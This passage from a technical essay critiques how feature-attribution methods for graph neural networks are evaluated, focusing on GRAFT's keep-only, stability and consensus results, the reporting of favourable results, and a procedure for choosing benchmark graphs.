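| Actor | 0.20 | 0.19–0.29 | 0.06–0.10 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

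On Texas, an average list of 20 words includes 10 or 11 that at least three architectures agree on, compared with less than one on Squirrel.

No graph does well on every measure. In their conclusion, Sahoo and Mishra cite a keep-only score of 0.903 (Coauthor-CS with GraphSAGE), a stability of 1.00 (Squirrel with GIN) and a consensus of 51–53% (Wisconsin and Texas). But GraphSAGE's stability on Coauthor-CS is 0.20, so two training runs share about seven of 20 words. GIN's keep-only score on Squirrel is at chance, and no architecture scores above 0.49 on Texas.

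The keep-only scores are also hard to compare between graphs, because both chance and the accuracy of the full network differ. A fairer number is the share of the network's lead over guessing that survives:

$$r = \frac{\text{keep-only score} - 1/C}{\text{accuracy with all features} - 1/C}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. For GraphSAGE, the published figures give:

| Graph | Keep-only | Full network | $r$ |
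|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 0.775 | 0.655 | 1.25 |
| Coauthor-CS | 0.903 | 0.920 | 0.98 |
| Cornell | 0.552 | 0.751 | 0.64 |
| Squirrel | 0.258 | 0.315 | 0.50 |
| Actor | 0.260 | 0.323 | 0.49 |
| Wisconsin | 0.444 | 0.741 | 0.45 |
| Photo | 0.262 | 0.895 | 0.18 |

Squirrel and Photo have almost the same keep-only score, but the Squirrel network keeps half of its small lead, while the Photo network keeps less than a fifth of its large one. These ratios are rough, because the keep-only score is an average over classes and the accuracy of the full network may not be. The value above 1 for CiteSeer is another reason for caution, because a network should rarely do better with 20 words than with all of them unless the choice of words gives away the class.

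### Does structure dominate on Chameleon and Squirrel?

Sahoo and Mishra conclude from the low keep-only scores on Chameleon and Squirrel that networks rely mainly on links on these datasets. This doesn't follow, because the test removes words and leaves every link in place. If only links mattered, the scores should be high.

The conclusion could still be true, since a GNN only detects links through the features passed along them. For example, a network might predict high traffic if an article's neighbours contain more than 500 words in total. It would in effect be counting links, regardless of which words the neighbours contain. An article with 40 neighbours of 20 words each has a total of 800. If the test keeps 20 random words out of Squirrel's 2,089, that total drops to about eight, and the network predicts low traffic for every article. But a network that uses hundreds of individual words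 would fail the test in the same way, so a low keep-only score isn't enough to tell the two apart.

The university web pages show that a network can rely heavily on features despite a low keep-only score. A GCN on Wisconsin has a keep-only score of 0.29, which Sahoo and Mishra attribute to a generally weaker feature signal. But removing the top 20 words lowers that network's accuracy by 32 percentage points, compared with 19 on Cora. The highest removal score among all 52 combinations of graph and architecture is also for web pages (0.331, Cornell with GraphSAGE).

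On Squirrel, the network's low accuracy is a simpler explanation. GraphSAGE reaches 31.5%, against 20% for guessing, so no test could show a large effect. Logistic regression on the words alone reaches 28.1%, and *Is Heterophily A Real Nightmare For Graph Neural Networks* (2021) lists 31.3% for a neural network that ignores the links. The links therefore seem to have added very little to GraphSAGE's accuracy. On Actor, logistic regression is slightly more accurate than the graph network (33.4% against 32.3%). A network could ignore the words, use the links and happen to match logistic regression's accuracy, but nothing in the results supports this.

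Links clearly help on Chameleon, where *Revealing the Pitfalls and Re-Evaluating the Advancement of Heterophilic Graph Learning* (2024) reports 64.2% accuracy for a GCN and 46.7% for a network that ignores links. Platonov and colleagues count 61% of Chameleon's articles as duplicates, so some of the GCN's advantage may come from recognising duplicates. On Actor and the three web-page graphs, the network that ignores links scores higher than the GCN, with 93.9% against 75.5% on Wisconsin.

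The remaining explanations concern dense features and the zero baseline. Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge that zero may be a poor baseline value on the Amazon and Wikipedia graphs. The results on Photo partly support this. Logistic regression trained on GRAFT's selected words, about 127 of 745, reaches 68.6%, close to the 72.2% it gets with all words. The selected words are informative, but GraphSAGE scores only 0.262 when it is given only 20 of them without retraining. Some of this gap arises because logistic regression had more words to use. The rest may arise because GraphSAGE never saw products with so few words during training.

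A tester can find out where the zero baseline does harm by replacing it with column averages in one place at a time. Replacing it only in Integrated Gradients would show whether the ranking was at fault, and replacing it only in the keep-only test would show whether the test was. Testing for reliance on structure requires the shuffling and rewiring controls instead.

### Perfectly stable and no better than guessing

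For every class, all five training runs of GIN on Squirrel produced the same list of top 20 words, whereas two random lists would share 0.2 words on average. Despite this agreement, the keep-only score is 0.200 with a standard deviation of 0.000, which is what a network gets if it assigns every article to the same class. Removing the top words changed the accuracy by only −0.003.

A failed network would explain all of these numbers. GIN adds up the neighbours' features without dividing by their number, and an article in Squirrel has 76 neighbours on average. After two layers the sums can become so large that training breaks down, and every hidden unit may then output zero for every article. In that case no word affects the output and all attributions are zero. The sorting routine breaks these ties in the same way each time, so the "top 20" could be the 20 columns it always returns first.

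This is a guess, because Sahoo and Mishra don't give GIN's accuracy on Squirrel, but it fits their other results for GIN. On Photo, stability is 0.951 and the keep-only score is 0.134, with chance at 0.125. On Computers, stability is 0.420 and the keep-only score is 0.106, with chance at 0.100, which could mean that only some of the five networks failed. Anyone with the trained networks could quickly settle the question by counting how many classes each one predicts and checking whether the attributions are all zero.

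The high stability on Cora is also questionable because several of the GCN runs behind it were probably the same trained network. With a GCN, Cora's stability is 0.902, while no other graph gets above 0.549. One of the paper's tables gives a keep-only score of 0.775 for the first seed, and another gives an average of 0.797 over five seeds, with a stability of exactly 1.000. Four runs at 0.797 and one at 0.775 would produce the 0.793 ± 0.009 in the main results. With lists of ten words, the standard deviation over five seeds is 0.000. Networks with different starting weights and training papers are unlikely to agree so closely. GRAFT always returns the same list for the same network, so if the runs did repeat a network, the 0.902 is no evidence of stability under retraining. Without the GCN, Cora's average stability falls from 0.43 to 0.28.

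Small classes can also inflate consensus. For the Texas class with a single page, all four architectures have to build their lists from that page. Suppose it contains 40 different words and each architecture picks 20 of them at random. The probability that at least three architectures pick a given word is then 5/16, so on average 12.5 words, or 63% of a list, would count as consensus. Sahoo and Mishra attribute the high agreement on web pages to a compact feature space, but Texas has more words than Cora. Class size seems a more likely cause of at least part of the agreement.

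Failed networks lower consensus. If GIN's list is meaningless, the other three architectures must all agree on a word for it to count. If each working network picks a given word with probability 1/2, GIN's failure reduces the chance of consensus from 5/16 to 1/8. Squirrel, Computers and Photo, the graphs where GIN appears to have failed, have three of the four lowest consensus scores. Sahoo and Mishra interpret Squirrel's low score as another sign that structure dominates.

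### Which results reach the main text

To test whether attribution finds more useful words than counting does, Sahoo and Mishra train one logistic regression on GRAFT's words and another on the most frequent words of each class. The main text presents six graphs, and an appendix adds four more:

| Graph | GRAFT's words | Frequent words | Difference | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 0.271 | 0.185 | +0.086 | yes |
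| Cornell | 0.724 | 0.703 | +0.021 | yes |
| Actor | 0.356 | 0.342 | +0.014 | yes |
| Cora | 0.496 | 0.486 | +0.010 | yes |
| Photo | 0.686 | 0.702 | −0.016 | yes |
| Coauthor-Physics | 0.708 | 0.784 | −0.076 | yes |
| Coauthor-CS | 0.772 | 0.763 | +0.009 | no |
| CiteSeer | 0.477 | 0.485 | −0.008 | no |
| PubMed | 0.640 | 0.684 | −0.044 | no |
| Wisconsin | 0.777 | 0.863 | −0.086 | no |

GRAFT wins on four of the six graphs in the main text, but on only five of all ten. The average difference is +0.007 for the six and −0.009 for the ten. The appendix is described as complete, but it omits Computers, Chameleon and Texas.

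The main text emphasises the gain on Squirrel, but the loss on Wisconsin is exactly as large and appears only in the appendix. The gain on Squirrel is also less impressive than it sounds. GRAFT's words score 0.271, but the frequent words they are compared with score 0.185, which is slightly worse than guessing.

Both tables show only the best architecture for each graph. If "best" means the highest accuracy with GRAFT's words, then the reported attribution accuracy is the highest of four results, while the frequency baseline has only one. If attribution had no real advantage and its four results varied around the baseline with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of them would still be about 0.02 higher on average, which is as large as the gains on Cornell, Actor, Cora and Coauthor-CS.

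The comparison of keep-only and removal scores uses just five graphs. On the keep-only score, GRAFT beats the frequent words on Cora, PubMed, Computers and Squirrel and loses on Coauthor-CS. Sahoo and Mishra say they treat differences below 0.01 as ties. By that rule, GRAFT's only win on the removal score is on Computers (0.306 against 0.284); it ties on Cora, PubMed and Squirrel and loses on Coauthor-CS. The table nevertheless marks Cora and PubMed as wins, with leads of 0.005 and 0.004.

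Even GRAFT's four wins on the keep-only score depend on the choice of architecture and seeds. Each of the five rows uses the architecture that gave GRAFT its highest keep-only score on that graph. According to the caption, the figures come from a single seed, but GRAFT's are five-seed averages. If the frequency figures do come from the first seed, GRAFT's matching score on Cora is 0.775 against 0.773 for frequency, which is another tie.

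Sahoo and Mishra may not have meant to select favourable results, and they deserve credit for publishing tables that make these checks possible. Most papers that test on three or four graphs can't be checked this way.

### When the best method changes with the data

The choice of data can also change which method performs best. Amara and colleagues compared explanation methods on synthetic graphs with planted motifs and on ten real graphs. Personalized PageRank did best on the synthetic graphs, although it does not use the trained network and scores links by how easily a random walk from the explained node reaches them. Saliency was among the least accurate methods on every synthetic dataset but had the best overall score on the real graphs, where PageRank did not stand out.

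They conclude that performance on the standard synthetic datasets is a poor guide to performance on real ones. They converted every explanation into its ten most important edges, so their result concerns edges, but it should still worry anyone who chooses a feature attribution method by its ranking on synthetic datasets.

The reason for the reversal is less clear, because the network was also less accurate on the real graphs. The GCN's accuracy was between 0.895 and 1 on the synthetic data, but only 0.51 to 0.54 on the three web-page graphs and 0.29 on Actor. Amara and colleagues found that wrong predictions lowered the scores of every method except saliency. Saliency may therefore have done best on the real graphs partly because the networks made so many mistakes there. Comparing the methods only on correct predictions, graph by graph, would separate the effect of wrong predictions from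 the effect of the type of graph.

The best method changed again on a third kind of data, a graph of about 289,000 nodes from the online marketplace eBay, where the task is to detect fraudulent transactions. GNNExplainer was clearly best, and gradient methods fell behind. Amara and colleagues explained only correct predictions here, so saliency could not gain an advantage on incorrect ones. They suggest that GNNExplainer did well because it scores edges and features separately.

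The way the eBay graph is built may be another reason, at least for Integrated Gradients. Every edge joins a transaction to something like an address or a payment method. Those other nodes have only zeros as features, so Integrated Gradients gives them a score of zero. An edge's score is the average of its two nodes' scores, so an edge between a fraudulent transaction and a stolen card gets the same score as an edge between that transaction and a harmless address. Filling in the empty features differently might have changed the ranking of methods.

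Nerini and colleagues expect the benchmark results for stability and running time to transfer well to a new dataset. They expect the results for pertinence and effective compactness, their two measures of how well an attribution reflects the model, to transfer only moderately. For those two, they advise checking 50–100 predictions on one's own data at first, and at least 200 before using a method in production.

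This is sensible advice, but the paper doesn't test it. It averages the results over datasets and never checks whether a method chosen on some datasets also performs best on another. With three classification graphs, it could have done this three times, leaving out a different graph each time.

The expectation about stability is safe mainly because Nerini and colleagues define stability by running a method repeatedly on the same trained network, so any method without a random component scores 1.00 on every dataset. Stability under retraining, however, ranges from 0.04 to 1.00 for a single method in GRAFT's results, and the benchmark by Nerini and colleagues provides no evidence that it transfers.

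Their recommended thresholds don't automatically transfer between datasets either. For node classification, they consider an explanation compact enough if changing at most 10% of the features changes the predicted class. On Cora, that limit is 143 features, but they stop counting at 100, so every explanation passes, including one that never changes the prediction. On GitHub, which has 128 features, the limit is 12.

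### A procedure for choosing datasets

The claim should determine the choice of datasets. Showing that a method ranks words correctly for two-layer GCNs on document graphs requires several kinds of document graph, but no molecular graphs. A claim about "graphs with node features" requires a much wider variety of datasets.

The graphs should differ in what a link means, what kind of features the nodes have, and how much the network needs those features. For example, a tester could combine PubMed, where a network depends heavily on the word features; Photo, where it can do well without them; Wisconsin, whose links are hyperlinks; and German credit, whose links are computed. This set is more informative than Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and Coauthor-CS, because a method can succeed on all four of those for the same reason.

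Homophily is less useful for choosing datasets than its popularity suggests, partly because published values disagree. For Cornell, the share of links that join nodes of the same class is 0.11 in the list by Sahoo and Mishra, 0.30 in *Revealing the Pitfalls and Re-Evaluating the Advancement of Heterophilic Graph Learning* and 0.57 in *Is Heterophily A Real Nightmare For Graph Neural Networks*. Testers should calculate homophily from the file they use.

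A tester should use the same architecture and training procedure on every graph, or run every architecture on every graph and publish all the results. Otherwise, differences in the results between graphs may be due to differences between the networks. The training procedure matters more than one might expect. A GCN on Cornell reached 53% in the study by Amara and colleagues and 82% in *Revealing the Pitfalls*.

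Before calculating any attribution, the tester should compare each network's accuracy with chance and with the share of the largest class, and count how many classes the network predicts. The tester must also set a rule for excluding networks in advance, such as excluding any network whose accuracy is less than halfway between guessing and perfect. That rule would keep GraphSAGE on Cornell, where its accuracy is 75%, and exclude it on Squirrel and Actor. The results table should still include the excluded networks, with the reason for their exclusion.

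The tester should also choose a method's settings on graphs that don't count towards the final result. On Cora, GRAFT gets a keep-only score of 0.79 when it averages over nodes and 0.34 when it takes the median. On Wisconsin, the median is slightly better (0.31 against 0.29). Sahoo and Mishra compared the two on Cora, CiteSeer and Wisconsin, chose the average, and then included all three graphs in the main results, which favours a setting that suits citation graphs.

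Related graphs should count as one family. GRAFT's 13 datasets form six families: citations, co-authorship, Amazon products, Wikipedia articles, university web pages and actors. If the differences in the logistic regression test are averaged within each family, GRAFT beats frequent words in only two, Wikipedia and actors. The Wikipedia result comes from Squirrel alone.

Counting families also shows how little evidence there is. If two methods were equally good, each would have a 1/64 chance of winning in all six families and a 7/64 chance, or 11%, of winning in at least five, so only a win in all six is convincing. Ten wins on 13 separate graphs would appear significant, with a probability of about 5%, but that calculation assumes the graphs are independent. Three of them are not, because they are sets of web pages with the same vocabulary size and the same five labels.

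This matters most for low-homophily graphs. The six standard ones come from only three sources. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) warned of the limitations of the web-page and Wikipedia graphs, and Platonov and colleagues added that the six graphs don't cover the range of patterns in real data. *Cost-Sensitive Neighborhood Aggregation for Heterophilous Graphs* (2026) still uses exactly these six, and mentions the duplicates. Using them lets researchers who propose a new network compare its accuracy with years of published results. Researchers who test feature attribution have few published scores to compare with, so they lose little by switching to cleaned or newer graphs.

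The claim should cover only the graphs and networks that were tested. Sahoo and Mishra write that the keep-only score rises with the length of the list on all 13 datasets and with all four architectures. The table they cite covers three datasets and one architecture, and on Wisconsin the score falls from 0.238 with five words to 0.222 with ten. Their results support a narrower claim, that on five citation and co-authorship graphs, a two-layer GCN or GraphSAGE gets an average accuracy of 0.67 to 0.90 across classes with 20 of GRAFT's words per class. Someone who wants to extend this claim to patents or court rulings could write down the score they expect on such a graph before running the test.
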